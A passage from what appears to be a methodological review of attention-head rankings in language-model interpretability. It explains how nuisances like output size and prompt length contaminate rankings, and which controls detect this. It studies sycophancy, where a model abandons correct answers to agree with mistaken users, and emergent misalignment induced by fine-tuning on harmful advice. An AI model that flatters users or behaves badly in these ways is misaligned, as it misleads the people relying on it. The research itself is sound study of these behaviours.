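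A similar comparison of sparse-autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B also shows a large generic overlap. Of the top 100 features for each category, sycophancy and false statements shared 41, false statements and sentiment shared 32, and sycophancy and sentiment shared 24, compared with about 0.15 expected by chance. Pandey accepts that the overlap concerns evaluating statements in general, with an emphasis on factual correctness.

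The preprint also tests whether the overlap arises because both lists come from the same few layers. It shuffles the heads' identities within each layer and recounts the overlap, keeping the number of top heads per layer fixed. In all eight models, the real overlap was significant at p < 0.0001. This rules out concentration by layer as the explanation, but not output size. If a few heads in each layer have larger outputs than their neighbours on every kind of prompt, shuffling destroys that pattern, so the real overlap will still look unusually high.

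### Could output size explain the rank correlation?

Over all heads, the two write-norm rankings correlate at 0.80 to 0.97. Such high values look like strong evidence for a shared mechanism, but a simple model shows how output size could produce them. Write the score of head h for contrast t as

‖Δ_h‖ = g_h × c_h,t

where g_h is the general size of the head's output and c_h,t is how selectively it responds to that contrast. Suppose that selectivity for one contrast is unrelated to selectivity for the other, so that there is no shared mechanism at all. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the two scores is then

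G / (G + C)

where G is the variance of log g_h across heads and C the variance of log c_h,t. A correlation of 0.80 requires G to be four times C, and a correlation of 0.95 requires it to be 19 times C. If selectivity typically differs between heads by a factor of 1.5, output size would have to differ by a factor of about 2.3 for the lower correlation and about 6 for the higher one. Differences of that order between heads in different layers would not be surprising.

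Sampling error has the same effect, because it raises the write norm of any head whose output varies a lot. Most heads in a large model probably respond little to either contrast, and their order in the ranking mainly reflects how much their outputs vary in general. This variation is likely to be similar in both contrasts, so the correlation could be high even if it came mostly from heads that do nothing relevant. Rankings computed from shuffled labels would show how high the correlation is from sampling error alone.

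Pandey's instructed-lying results suggest that the correlation over all heads is a poor guide to whether two behaviours share their most important heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the rankings for instructed lying and sycophancy correlated at 0.74, but their top heads overlapped no more than those for unrelated contrasts. In Phi-4, the ranking for instructed lying correlated more closely with the sycophancy ranking than the ranking for false statements did (0.89 against 0.80), but it shared fewer top heads with it (10 of 40, against 16).

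Two scores can also be related when their highest-ranked heads differ. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. In seven of twelve models, the top 2 per cent of heads by each score did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the top function-vector heads were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the scores were clearly related. A count of shared top heads misses this relation because it treats a head just below the cut-off the same as one at the bottom.

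### Whether the causal tests settle it

Removing a large but irrelevant output shouldn't affect the model's answer much, so causal tests can help to distinguish heads that influence a behaviour from heads that merely have large outputs. When Pandey set the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, the model's rate of agreement with mistaken users rose from 28 to 81 per cent. Pandey also removed random heads with output matrices of the same norm, and measured how far removing each group shifted the model's preference between agreeing and disagreeing. Removing the shared heads shifted it by 3.91 in Gemma-2-2B, against 0.61 for the matched heads, and by 4.60 against 0.17 in Llama-3.3-70B. In Mistral-7B the difference was small (0.45 against 0.31).

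These results show that large weights alone don't explain the effect on sycophancy. But the match is imperfect, because two heads with equally large output matrices can write vectors of very different lengths. Matching heads on the typical length of their outputs would be a better control. The test also measures how the selected heads affect only one behaviour, while the claimed overlap is between two.

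For the second behaviour, the results don't support a shared mechanism. Zeroing the same 13 heads barely changed Gemma-2-2B's accuracy at judging statements true or false, which was 70 per cent instead of 69. The corresponding figures were 68.5 and 67.5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B, and 50 per cent both before and after in Qwen3-8B, which is no better than guessing if half the statements are true. Pandey's explanation is that the heads are needed to resist a user's pressure but not to judge facts. If so, they are also unlikely to be general-purpose heads that every task needs. But if they were part of one mechanism for both tasks, removing them should have damaged both, unless other heads can take over for only one of them.

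The direction of the effect also varies between models. Zeroing the shared heads raised sycophancy by 53 points in Gemma-2-2B and lowered it by 61 points in Qwen3-8B. In the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect on the rate of agreement. Pandey attributes this to redundancy in large models. Other interventions on the same heads did have effects in these models.

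Activation patching avoids the problem of size more directly because it scores each head by its effect on the answer. Pandey ranked heads this way for both contrasts in three models. The top 15 lists shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B, 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. All three overlaps are above chance, but Llama's 3 of 15 is a much smaller fraction than the 21 of 32 found by ranking the same model's heads by write norm. The Llama result is probably the most reliable, as it used 150 prompt pairs instead of 30. Patching scores and write norms correlated at only 0.41 to 0.61, so the write norm is a rough substitute for a causal ranking.

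The preprint's most detailed test uses path patching, which changes what one component passes to another while leaving its other effects unchanged. Across 275 connections between components in Gemma-2-2B, the effects for sycophancy and for false statements correlated at 0.993. This is better evidence than the write-norm correlation because each effect is a change in the answer. But it has a similar gap, because some connections may be strong for any yes-or-no question, and the preprint reports no corresponding figure for sentiment or topic.

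### Same position, different direction

Two behaviours can have the same top heads even if those heads write different things for each. If a head's class difference is (3, 0) for one behaviour and (0, 3) for another, its write norm is 3 for both, but the cosine between the two differences is zero. Position overlap, the number of shared top heads, measures whether the same heads change their output most. The cosine between a head's two class differences is the more relevant test of shared content because it measures whether the output changes in the same direction.

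In Gemma-3-27B, the top lists for sycophancy and false statements shared 8 of 15 heads, about 70 times the number expected by chance, yet the mean cosine over the top 20 heads was 0.06. Pandey traced the overlap to the first layer, where head outputs were about 100 times as large as in other layers, and excluded the model from the head-by-head analysis. The exclusion is reasonable, but the case clearly shows that output size alone can produce a highly significant overlap.

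The table of six models shows a milder version of the same gap. Qwen3-8B has one of the largest overlaps and the lowest mean cosine, while Phi-4 has the smallest overlap and the second-highest cosine. In five of the six models, at least one of the top 20 heads writes in partly opposite directions for the two contrasts. The mean cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 are still far above those expected from random directions in so many dimensions, but shuffled labels give a better baseline. For directions taken from the whole residual stream, Pandey found that one shuffle in twenty gave a cosine above a threshold that ranged from 0.30 to 0.50 across models. Activations evidently vary along a few dominant directions, so even meaningless contrasts tend to align. In Llama-3.1-8B, the real cosine was 0.44, only slightly above the threshold of 0.38.

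Heads that ranked high for both sycophancy and false statements often also ranked high for agreement on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Yet the opinion direction had an absolute cosine below 0.14 with the direction for factual correctness in every model tested. Pandey describes this as the same head positions writing in a different direction, and reports that the three lists overlap at 51 to 1,755 times the level expected by chance. The lower figure, for Gemma-2-2B, amounts to 4 heads out of 15. The three-way overlap contained 23 of the 25 shared heads in Qwen3-8B, but only 24 of 57 in Llama-3.1-70B. Zeroing these heads had small effects on opinion agreement, raising it in some models and lowering it in others. The heads' high rank for opinions may therefore have little to do with how the model forms its answer.

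### When the labels come from the model's own behaviour

Genadi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about sycophancy and truth. In Gemma-3-4B, only 32 per cent of the top 32 heads for sycophancy, or about ten heads, were also among the top 32 for truthfulness. The model has 272 heads, so about four (32²/272) would overlap by chance, and the excess is modest. The mean cosine between a head's two probe directions was −0.22.

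The negative sign is less of a conflict than it seems, because Genadi and colleagues compared sycophancy with *truth* and Pandey compared it with *falsehood*. A cosine of −0.22 in one study therefore corresponds to +0.22 in the other. Unlike Pandey, Genadi and colleagues ranked heads by probe accuracy and compared logistic-regression directions instead of differences of means.

The labels probably matter more. Genadi and colleagues labelled each dialogue by whether the model abandoned its correct answer after the user objected. The user is wrong in both classes, so a head that only detects the user's mistake wouldn't separate them. Pandey's contrast varies whether the user is wrong, regardless of what the model does. Both results may well be right, and detecting an error and giving in to it may depend mostly on different heads. The steering results are consistent with this. Steering along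 the truthful direction made Gemma's answers more accurate but didn't change the rate of sycophantic switches. Steering along the sycophancy direction reduced the switches and had little effect on the accuracy of the first answer.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, also took sycophancy labels from the model's behaviour, but used whole-layer activations. They asked a model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer, and looked for cases in which the model changed its answer to agree. They trained logistic probes on other kinds of true and false statements and tested them on these cases. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probes reached only 0.62 in the chat version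 of Llama-70B and 0.59 in the chat version of Llama-8B, compared with 0.74 in both base models.

Pandey, by contrast, found that probes trained on sycophancy prompts detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models. Pandey attributes the disagreement to the kind of probe, arguing that full logistic probes overfit to each task while differences of means capture what the tasks share. But the transfer test, as described in the preprint, used a logistic probe on the whole residual stream, so the difference in labels is a more likely cause.

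A common direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, and it performed well on each, including sycophancy. They conclude that some directions are common to many kinds of truth and others are specific to one. However, the model may not use a common direction even if a probe can read it. In Llama-8B, steering along most of the specific directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the common one slightly weakened it.

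Their results also include a warning about cosines. A probe's direction can have large components along which the activations barely vary, and these affect the cosine but not the probe's output. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the activations have variance 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, the cosine weighted by these variances is +0.83, and probes along the two directions give similar scores on nearly every activation. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine explained 56 per cent. Nobody seems to have computed the weighted cosine between the sycophancy and truth directions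 of single heads, where it could differ from the low cosine that Genadi and colleagues found between logistic probes.

### Heads shared by separately fine-tuned models

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared rankings across models instead of across prompts. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they used the mean difference between activations on misaligned and aligned responses as a direction. They inserted each fine-tuned head's output into the original model, one head at a time, and scored the head by how far this moved the layer 23 activations in that direction.

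Of 368 candidate heads, three ranked in the top five for all three copies. The number expected by chance is 5³/368², or about 0.001. All the top heads were in layers 17 to 22, just before the layer where the researchers measured the effect, but even among the 96 heads in those layers the expected number is only 0.014. The full rankings correlated at 0.46 to 0.60, well below Pandey's values. This score has an advantage over the write norm because a head with a large output that fine-tuning left unchanged scores zero.

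The three rankings aren't fully independent, though. The copies began with the same weights, and the researchers computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of responses, which the medical copy had written. Heads near layer 23 that strongly pass on almost any change could rank high for any fine-tuned copy. Haseeb and Tahir trained a fourth copy on harmless medical advice, and ranking its heads would show whether the same three rank highest there too.

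They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model while the copy answered each of nine test prompts 16 times. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, no change (%) | Top five heads replaced (%) | Random heads replaced, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
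| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

In each copy, the selected heads reduced misalignment more than any of the ten random sets did. The random sets match the selected heads by layer but not by how much fine-tuning changed their outputs, so some of the difference could be because fine-tuning changed the selected heads more.

Haseeb and Tahir also tested whether the three common heads have the same function in each copy, which neither a count of shared positions nor a cosine can show. They inserted the three heads' outputs from one fine-tuned copy into another and measured how strongly the recipient preferred misaligned responses to aligned ones. On average, the inserted outputs recovered between 59 and 119 per cent of the effect of the recipient's own heads. This is direct evidence that later layers respond to these outputs in much the same way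 in all three copies. However, the test used only nine pairs of fixed responses. None of the inserted outputs came from the harmless copy, so some of the recovered effect could be due to changes that any fine-tuning on advice would produce.

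## How can one tell that a ranking is contaminated?

A contaminated ranking can look exactly like a sound one. Its top heads classify held-out prompts well, and their order barely changes as the researcher adds prompts. But many kinds of contamination leave traces in saved activations. A researcher can test for these traces without intervening on the model, although each test misses some contamination.

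| Test | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | Sampling error, overfitting, inflated scores of heads with variable outputs | Any nuisance correlated with the label |
| Control task | Heads that mainly carry the identity of a word or other recurring item | Any nuisance correlated with the label |
| Random heads from the same layers | A ranking that mostly reflects depth, or hardly separates the heads | A nuisance that a few heads carry |
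| Contrasts that vary only a nuisance | Any nuisance the researcher thinks to vary | Unsuspected nuisances |
| Share of d in a nuisance subspace | A tilt of d towards known nuisances | Unsuspected nuisances, constant outputs |
| Repeat on halves, templates and datasets | Sampling error, nuisances tied to one format or source | Nuisances common to every version |

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

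The easiest test is to assign the labels to the prompts at random, keeping the class sizes the same, and repeat the whole analysis, including estimating d. Several hundred repetitions show the range of scores each head could get by chance. If the prompts come in matched pairs, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs.

The top head needs a stricter comparison, with the highest score across all heads in each shuffle, because the highest of many scores is high even when no head carries anything relevant. Suppose a researcher tests a probe on each of a model's 1,024 heads with 1,180 balanced prompts, and none of the heads carries the behaviour. Each accuracy then has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points around 50 per cent, and the best of 1,024 independent heads will typically reach nearly 55 per cent. If the highest shuffled score matches or exceeds the real top score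 in b of m shuffles, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Shuffling the labels can't detect a nuisance that correlates with the label, because it breaks the label's links with both the nuisance and the behaviour. If the positive prompts are longer, a head that encodes only prompt length will score far above the range of its scores with shuffled labels. For the ranking of supposed bias heads that Alam examined, shuffling reduced split-half reliability in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.950 to 0.037, which rules out noise but not a confound.

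A control task tests whether a probe succeeds by memorising individual items. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019, and Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use them with probes for grammatical and other properties of words. They give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Unlike shuffled labels, these can be learned by a probe if the activations carry the identity of the word. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. A head with 85 per cent accuracy on the real task and 80 per cent on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, so it would rank below a head with 78 and 55 per cent, which has a selectivity of 23 points.

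Head rankings usually rely on activations at the last token of a prompt, which is often the same token in every prompt. A control task then has to assign random labels based on some other item that recurs. For statements about cities, a researcher could give each city a random label and test the probe on new statements about the same cities. Heads that mainly carry the city's name would do well on this task, so they would lose their high rank once the control score is subtracted. But the subtraction doesn't remove the effect of length or register, because the random labels have no systematic relation to either.

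### Random heads from the same layers

If the top heads are special, they should do clearly better than other heads in the same layers. Probe accuracy often varies with depth, so even arbitrarily chosen heads from layers with high probe accuracy would look impressive when compared with heads from the whole model.

In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on probes that detect false statements. For each layer, they picked the head whose probe had the highest AUROC on the training data, then averaged these probes' outputs over all layers. They repeated this with the lowest-ranked head from each layer, and with a random head from each layer, averaging the random-head results over 50 draws.

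| Model | Benchmark | Best heads, AUROC | Random heads, AUROC | Worst heads, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | HaluEval2 | 0.808 | 0.804 | 0.787 |
| Llama-2-7B | TrueFalse | 0.954 | 0.947 | 0.917 |
| Llama-2-7B | HELM | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HaluEval2 | 0.839 | 0.833 | 0.820 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TrueFalse | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.962 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HELM | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.881 |
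| Qwen2.5-7B | HaluEval2 | 0.822 | 0.819 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TrueFalse | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.962 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HELM | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.879 |

Choosing the best heads improved the result by at most 0.007 over choosing random ones, and choosing the worst lowered it by at most 0.037. Averaging the top five heads in each layer instead of using one changed the result by no more than 0.001. On HaluEval2, the outputs of probes within a layer had a mean correlation of 0.65 to 0.75, and the effective rank of these correlations was between 3.5 and 5.7, although each layer has 28 or 32 heads. In these models, one can learn little about a head from its high rank for truthfulness, because most other heads in the layer carry nearly the same information.

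The result probably understates the differences between individual heads, since it is an average over 28 or 32 layers. Within a layer, the standard deviation of AUROC among heads was 5 to 7 per cent of the mean. The benchmark may also matter, since many heads in LLaMA-7B performed at chance when Li and colleagues tested them on TruthfulQA.

A ranking can be contaminated even if its chosen heads do much better than random heads. If prompt length predicts the label, for example, a few heads whose outputs encode prompt length would also do much better. A small gap suggests that the ranking hardly separates the chosen heads from random ones.

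### Why beating random directions is weak evidence

Many studies compare the probe direction d with random directions. In a stream of D dimensions, the squared cosine between d and a random direction is 1/D on average. For D = 4,096 that is 0.024 per cent, so almost any direction estimated from real activations will have a higher squared cosine with d.

A contaminated direction passes this test easily. In the earlier three-head example, d was 1.8u + 2.3v, where u carries the behaviour and v the nuisance. v accounts for 62 per cent of the squared length of d. In 4,096 dimensions, that is about 2,500 times the share for a random direction, although v carries none of the behaviour.

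*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), a preprint on whole-layer directions, compares concept directions with random ones by intervening on the model. Henry computed difference-of-means directions for 17 concepts in 29 models, using 250 prompt pairs per concept. He then projected each direction out of the residual stream and measured how much the separation between the two classes fell at the final layer. It fell by 66.3 per cent on average, compared with 0.07 per cent for random directions. Removing the concept direction reduced the separation more than removing any of the ten random directions did in each of 472 combinations of concept and model, though Henry had first excluded 21 combinations in which removing the concept direction didn't reduce the separation at all.

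This shows that the loss of separation depends on which direction is removed. Projecting out an arbitrary direction does almost nothing, so damage from the procedure can't explain the effect. But Henry used the same kind of contrast to find the direction and measure the separation, so any nuisance that distinguishes the classes would contribute to both. The size of the advantage isn't informative either. The concept direction was typically about 2,550 times as effective as a random one, but Henry points out that this ratio roughly doubles when the model's width doubles, because random directions then overlap less with everything.

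A closer control also changed one of the preprint's conclusions. Henry takes each direction from a layer where it has stopped rotating from one layer to the next. At first this seemed to help, because removing directions just after that point reduced the final separation more than removing them at the layer of greatest separation in 341 of 493 cases. But when Henry compared the chosen layers with others at a similar depth, the chosen layers gave the larger reduction in only 263 of 493 cases, which is no better than chance. The advantage came from intervening later in the model. A comparison with random directions could not have shown this, since removing directions from either set of layers would have reduced the separation more than removing random ones.

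Directions fitted to shuffled labels are a better baseline for a head ranking than random directions because they reflect how the activations vary. Directions for suspected nuisance variables, such as length, are better still. If ranking heads along a length direction gives nearly the same order as ranking them along d, much of d's apparent success may be due to length.

### Contrasts that vary only the nuisance

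Before ranking any heads, a researcher can check whether a suspected nuisance variable predicts the label by itself. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on statement length alone. Its AUROC was at most 0.555 on their three benchmarks, at least 0.25 below their detector's, so length explains little of the detector's success.

The same check is less reassuring in another study. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) studies a probe that predicts whether a model's answer is correct. He reports an AUROC of 0.36 for answer length alone and doesn't regard length as a likely explanation of the results. But shorter answers were more often correct, and a probe can use this reversed relation as easily as a direct one, so an AUROC of 0.36 is as informative as 0.64.

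The features in that study may also contain length by construction. They measure how far a head's attention departs from an even spread over the T tokens available to it:

divergence = log T − H

where H is the entropy of the attention weights. If a head always divides its attention evenly among four tokens, H stays at log 4 and the divergence rises with every token added to the text. The full probe reached an AUROC of 0.858, so length can't explain everything, but some heads may have ranked higher because of it.

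The next step is to rank the heads on the nuisance. For length, the researcher writes pairs of long and short prompts that don't differ in truthfulness, computes the same head score for this contrast, and correlates the length ranking with the truthfulness ranking. Differences in output size can make any two rankings correlate, so the comparison needs a baseline from unrelated contrasts, such as the sentiment and topic contrasts that Pandey used. A correlation with the length ranking is suspicious only if it is clearly higher than this baseline.

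It is tempting to save work by sorting the original prompts into long and short ones, but this fails when length and label go together. Suppose that they agree on a fraction ρ of a balanced set of prompts, and that head h adds s_h u on positive prompts and k_h v on long ones. The class differences for the two ways of sorting are then

sorted by label: s_h u + (2ρ − 1) k_h v

sorted by length: (2ρ − 1) s_h u + k_h v

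If ρ = 1, these are the same vector, so the rankings are identical regardless of what the heads carry. At ρ = 0.95, a head that carries only the behaviour still gets nine tenths of its behaviour score in the length ranking.

The strong correlation between Alam's length and fairness rankings was misleading because both rankings came from the same responses, in which length and fairness went together. More checks on the same kind of data strengthened the wrong conclusion. Scoring just the first 12 tokens of each response changed the correlation by only 0.011, after allowing for the examples this excluded. Among direct answers, weakening the role-play instruction strengthened the correlation from −0.725 to −0.970. Alam then predicted that the score would have almost no correlation with the fairness label on new prompts that separated length from fairness, but this was wrong under every prompt.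 Alam concludes that a correlational check can show that a score is confounded, but not what it is confounded with.

The most direct way to avoid the problem is to create each negative prompt by editing a positive one. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026), a benchmark of methods for combining the activations of many tokens into one vector, does this for 7 of its 17 concepts. For hedging, for example, rules remove or replace the hedging words in a passage, and the two versions may differ in length by at most 25 tokens. For the other 10 concepts, positive and negative passages come from different sources, although nearly all passages in the benchmark are 300 to 500 tokens long.

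Every method exceeded an AUROC of 0.90 on six unmatched concepts, including academic tone and code documentation, but on five of the seven matched concepts, performance was close to chance. Differences in topic or source may well have made the unmatched concepts easier to detect. But matching isn't the only difference between the groups, because academic tone affects a whole passage, while hedging may depend on a few words. The benchmark also uses whole-layer activations, so it doesn't show how matching would change a ranking of heads.

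### How much of d lies in the nuisance subspace

Nuisance contrasts also provide a way to measure contamination in d itself. For each suspected nuisance, the researcher computes a difference of means at the same layer and token position as d, with the behaviour balanced. Together these vectors span a nuisance subspace of k dimensions. If P is the matrix that projects onto this subspace, the share of d inside it is

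R = ‖P d‖² / ‖d‖²

For a randomly oriented subspace, the expected share is k/D. With k = 5 nuisances and D = 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.12 per cent. Wang and colleagues use the same baseline in their study of concept learning when measuring how strongly the gradients of a model's training loss concentrate in a probe's subspace.

As with random directions, this baseline is too easy to exceed. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and prompt length may well lie along one of the large ones. If Σ is the covariance of the activations, a difference of means from shuffled labels has an expected share of about

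tr(PΣ) / tr(Σ)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is the fraction of the activations' total variance that lies in the nuisance subspace. If the fraction is 10 per cent, even a meaningless contrast will typically have about 10 per cent of its squared length there. Wang and colleagues deal with a similar problem by subtracting the value for a control task. For a head ranking, the simplest solution is to compute R for several hundred shuffled versions of d and see whether the real value stands out.

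A small share can still change the order of the heads. When the nuisance direction is perpendicular to the behaviour direction, R equals sin² φ, where φ is the angle by which d tilts away from the behaviour direction. In the three-head example, head B passed head C at 13 degrees (a share of 5 per cent) and head A at 22 degrees (14 per cent). Finding that 95 per cent of d lies outside the nuisance subspace therefore does not show that the ranking is correct.

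Repeating the calculation for each head's class difference shows which heads are responsible. The nuisance share is zero for head A, 99 per cent for head B and 20 per cent for head C. If the behaviour occupies several directions, the comparison is between two subspaces and requires the principal angles described earlier.

A share can be high even when the prompts are balanced, because the model may represent the behaviour and the nuisance along overlapping directions. In Klein's restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food sentiment overlap so much that even a perfectly clean service direction would have between 42 and 69 per cent of its squared length along the food direction. Recomputing d on prompts that balance the nuisance helps to separate the two causes. If the share falls sharply, the imbalance was the main cause. If it stays high, the directions overlap, and projecting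 out the nuisance will also remove part of the behaviour, as the next section discusses.

### Repeating the ranking

A ranking is unreliable if it changes when the researcher repeats the analysis. Whether a stable ranking is evidence against contamination depends on what changed between the repetitions.

Ranking the heads separately on two random halves of the prompts tests only for sampling error. Any imbalance in the prompts is present in both halves, so it makes the rankings agree. Because each half has fewer prompts, researchers often convert the correlation r between the two rankings into an estimate for the full set, 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.90 becomes 0.95.

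The top of a ranking can be unstable even when the scores are fairly precise. Guo and colleagues selected the best layer for their detector in each of five training sets, any two of which shared three quarters of their examples. All five selections agreed in only 4 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Several layers were evidently about equally good, and heads with similar scores would swap ranks in the same way.

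A high overall correlation can hide this instability. Agarwal compared the AUROC of 19 methods on 17 concepts at different layers of the same model and found rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. But some concepts are much easier than others at every layer, which alone would make the correlation high. For causation and contrast in Llama-3.1-8B, a coefficient of agreement between layers was only 0.34. Similarly, if late heads always score higher than early ones, two rankings over all heads will correlate well even if the order within each layer is arbitrary. It is safer to compute the correlation within layers and to count the heads that both rankings place in the top K.

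Testing the same questions in new templates, with different wordings or formats, can expose nuisances that splitting the data into random halves can't. If a ranking depends on how prompts end or how long the answers are, changing the template should change the ranking. New datasets also change the topic and the source of the labels. A ranking that stays the same across templates and datasets is less likely to depend on one format or source, but it could still reflect a nuisance they all share, since false statements might contain rarer words than true ones in every dataset.

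Van Dijk's study of attention divergence found heads that don't carry over between datasets. The study trained a sparse logistic probe on the divergence scores of all heads at once, using three models and four question-answering or mathematics datasets. A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero during training, and the heads that remain count as selected. The probe didn't select the same head on all four datasets in any model, though it selected one head in Mistral-7B on three.

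A sparse probe can rank different heads highly on different datasets even if the same heads carry uncertainty in all of them. When many features contain the same information, the probe keeps a few and drops the rest, and small changes in the data can alter which ones it keeps. Such redundancy seems likely here, because removing the 50 highest-ranked heads from the probe's input slightly raised its AUROC on one dataset, from 0.858 to 0.872. The datasets also differed in format, with single-letter answers in one and answers of up to 256 tokens in another. Scoring each head separately would be a fairer test of whether the ranking is stable.

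Van Dijk also reports that no head position was common to all three models, but this is not evidence about stability, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 5 in one model has no particular relation to head 5 in a separately trained model. The scores also describe where heads attend, not what they write, so the results apply only indirectly to rankings along a probe direction.

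### The bias heads in detail

Alam's audit covers most of these tests on a single ranking, and it illustrates how a repeatable ranking can still be hard to interpret. The method under examination, DiffHeads, scores a head on a set of responses by

S_h = (1/n) Σ_r max(0, a_h(r) · v̂)²

where r runs over the n response tokens, a_h(r) is the head's output at token r, and v̂ is a reference direction of length one. In Alam's implementation, v̂ comes from the activations at the first eight tokens of the responses. Alam took the top 20 heads for unfair responses and discarded any that were also in the top 20 for fair ones, which left ten in both Qwen and Llama.

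This formula introduces several of the distortions described earlier. Because of the squaring, doubling a head's outputs quadruples its score. Because the average is taken within one set of responses, a constant output along v̂ raises the score. The heads also write part of the activations that define v̂, so the method measures each head against a direction that the head helped create.

The published description of DiffHeads doesn't specify which layer the reference direction comes from, so Alam tried both the final layer and each head's own layer. In Qwen, the two versions each selected ten heads, and only two heads were in both selections, although each ranking had a split-half reliability above 0.90. Comparing random halves of the data can't reveal that the ranking depends on the choice of layer, because both halves use the same reference.

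Changing the way the model answers had a similar effect. Alam compared Qwen's head ranking from direct answers with its ranking from step-by-step reasoning. After correcting for the unreliability of each ranking, the correlation was only 0.286 to 0.489, depending on the reference layer. This suggests that the ranking depends strongly on the form of the answer, but the evidence is slight because only nine of the step-by-step responses counted as unfair, and Llama produced too few for the calculation.

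In the four-prompt experiment described earlier, the choice of prompt explained more of the variation in the ten heads' score than answer length or the fairness label did. Length can't account for the prompts' effects, because the prompts for one short sentence and for step-by-step reasoning both raised the score, while the prompt for a detailed answer, which produced answers of intermediate length, lowered it. The four prompts differed in wording, instruction position and response format, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

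Alam also intervened on the models, mainly to check that the experiment could detect an effect if there was one. Setting the selected heads to zero didn't make the answers to 80 new questions fairer. In one of the four combinations of model and reference layer, the rate of unfair answers seemed to fall by 12.7 percentage points, but Alam excluded that result because 31 per cent of the responses could no longer be classified. For comparison, Alam zeroed a reverse set of heads, which ranked high for fair responses but not for unfair ones. This changed 8 of Qwen's answers and 13 of Llama's from fair to unfair, and none from unfair to fair (combined p = 2.7 × 10⁻⁵).

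Alam takes this as proof that the experiment was sensitive enough, but that p-value only tests whether changes in the two directions were equally common, not whether the reverse set differs from random heads. Of nine usable random sets from the same layers in Qwen, three also changed answers only from fair to unfair, with 7, 12 and 19 changes. Qwen's reverse set is therefore unremarkable. The evidence from Llama is better, because there the reverse set raised the rate of unfair answers above the range for all eight usable random sets.

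With the other choice of reference layer, the heads that the method selected as sources of bias in Qwen behaved just like the reverse set. Zeroing them changed eight answers from fair to unfair and none from unfair to fair. Because a fair answer here is a refusal to choose, Alam suggests that both sides of the ranking may pick out heads involved in refusing.

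## How can the shared component be removed, and what does removal cost?

The safest way to repair a contaminated ranking is to change the prompts so that the nuisance doesn't differ between the two sets, because then it can't contribute to a head's class difference. If that isn't possible, a researcher can subtract the nuisance from the activations, but this requires an estimate of the nuisance direction and can also remove part of the behaviour's signal.

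### Balancing the prompts

The simplest design uses matched pairs. Each positive prompt has a negative partner of the same length, topic and format, and a head's class difference is the average difference within pairs:

Δ_h = (1/n) Σ_i [a_h(x_i⁺) − a_h(x_i⁻)]

Anything the two prompts in a pair share cancels in the subtraction. Pairing also reduces sampling error. If a head's outputs on paired prompts have a correlation of r, the error variance is (1 − r) times what it would be for unpaired prompts. At r = 0.8, 200 pairs give the same error variance as 1,000 unpaired prompts in each class.

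*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes matched prompts for probing Llama-3.1-8B. The negative prompts resemble the positive ones in meaning but omit the concept, and some are deliberately hard cases that come close to it.

Matching can also introduce a nuisance variable. If a researcher makes every false statement by inserting "not" into a true one, negation separates the classes perfectly. Counterbalancing avoids this by including "not" in half the statements in each class.

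Existing data can often be rebalanced without writing new prompts. Let m₁₀ be a head's mean output on prompts that have the behaviour but not the nuisance, and define m₁₁, m₀₁ and m₀₀ in the same way. The balanced class difference is

Δ_h = ½ [(m₁₁ − m₀₁) + (m₁₀ − m₀₀)]

Each bracket compares prompts that are alike in the nuisance, so the nuisance cancels even if it agrees with the label on 90 per cent of prompts. However, the estimate then relies heavily on the few prompts where the two disagree. If they agree on a fraction ρ of a balanced set, and the outputs are equally noisy in all four groups, the error variance grows by a factor of

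1 / (4ρ(1 − ρ))

This is 2.8 at 90 per cent agreement and 25 at 99 per cent. At 100 per cent, two of the groups are empty and the formula can't be used.

For a nuisance that varies continuously, such as length L, the researcher can fit a regression to each head's outputs:

a_h(x) = α_h + β_h T(x) + γ_h L(x) + error

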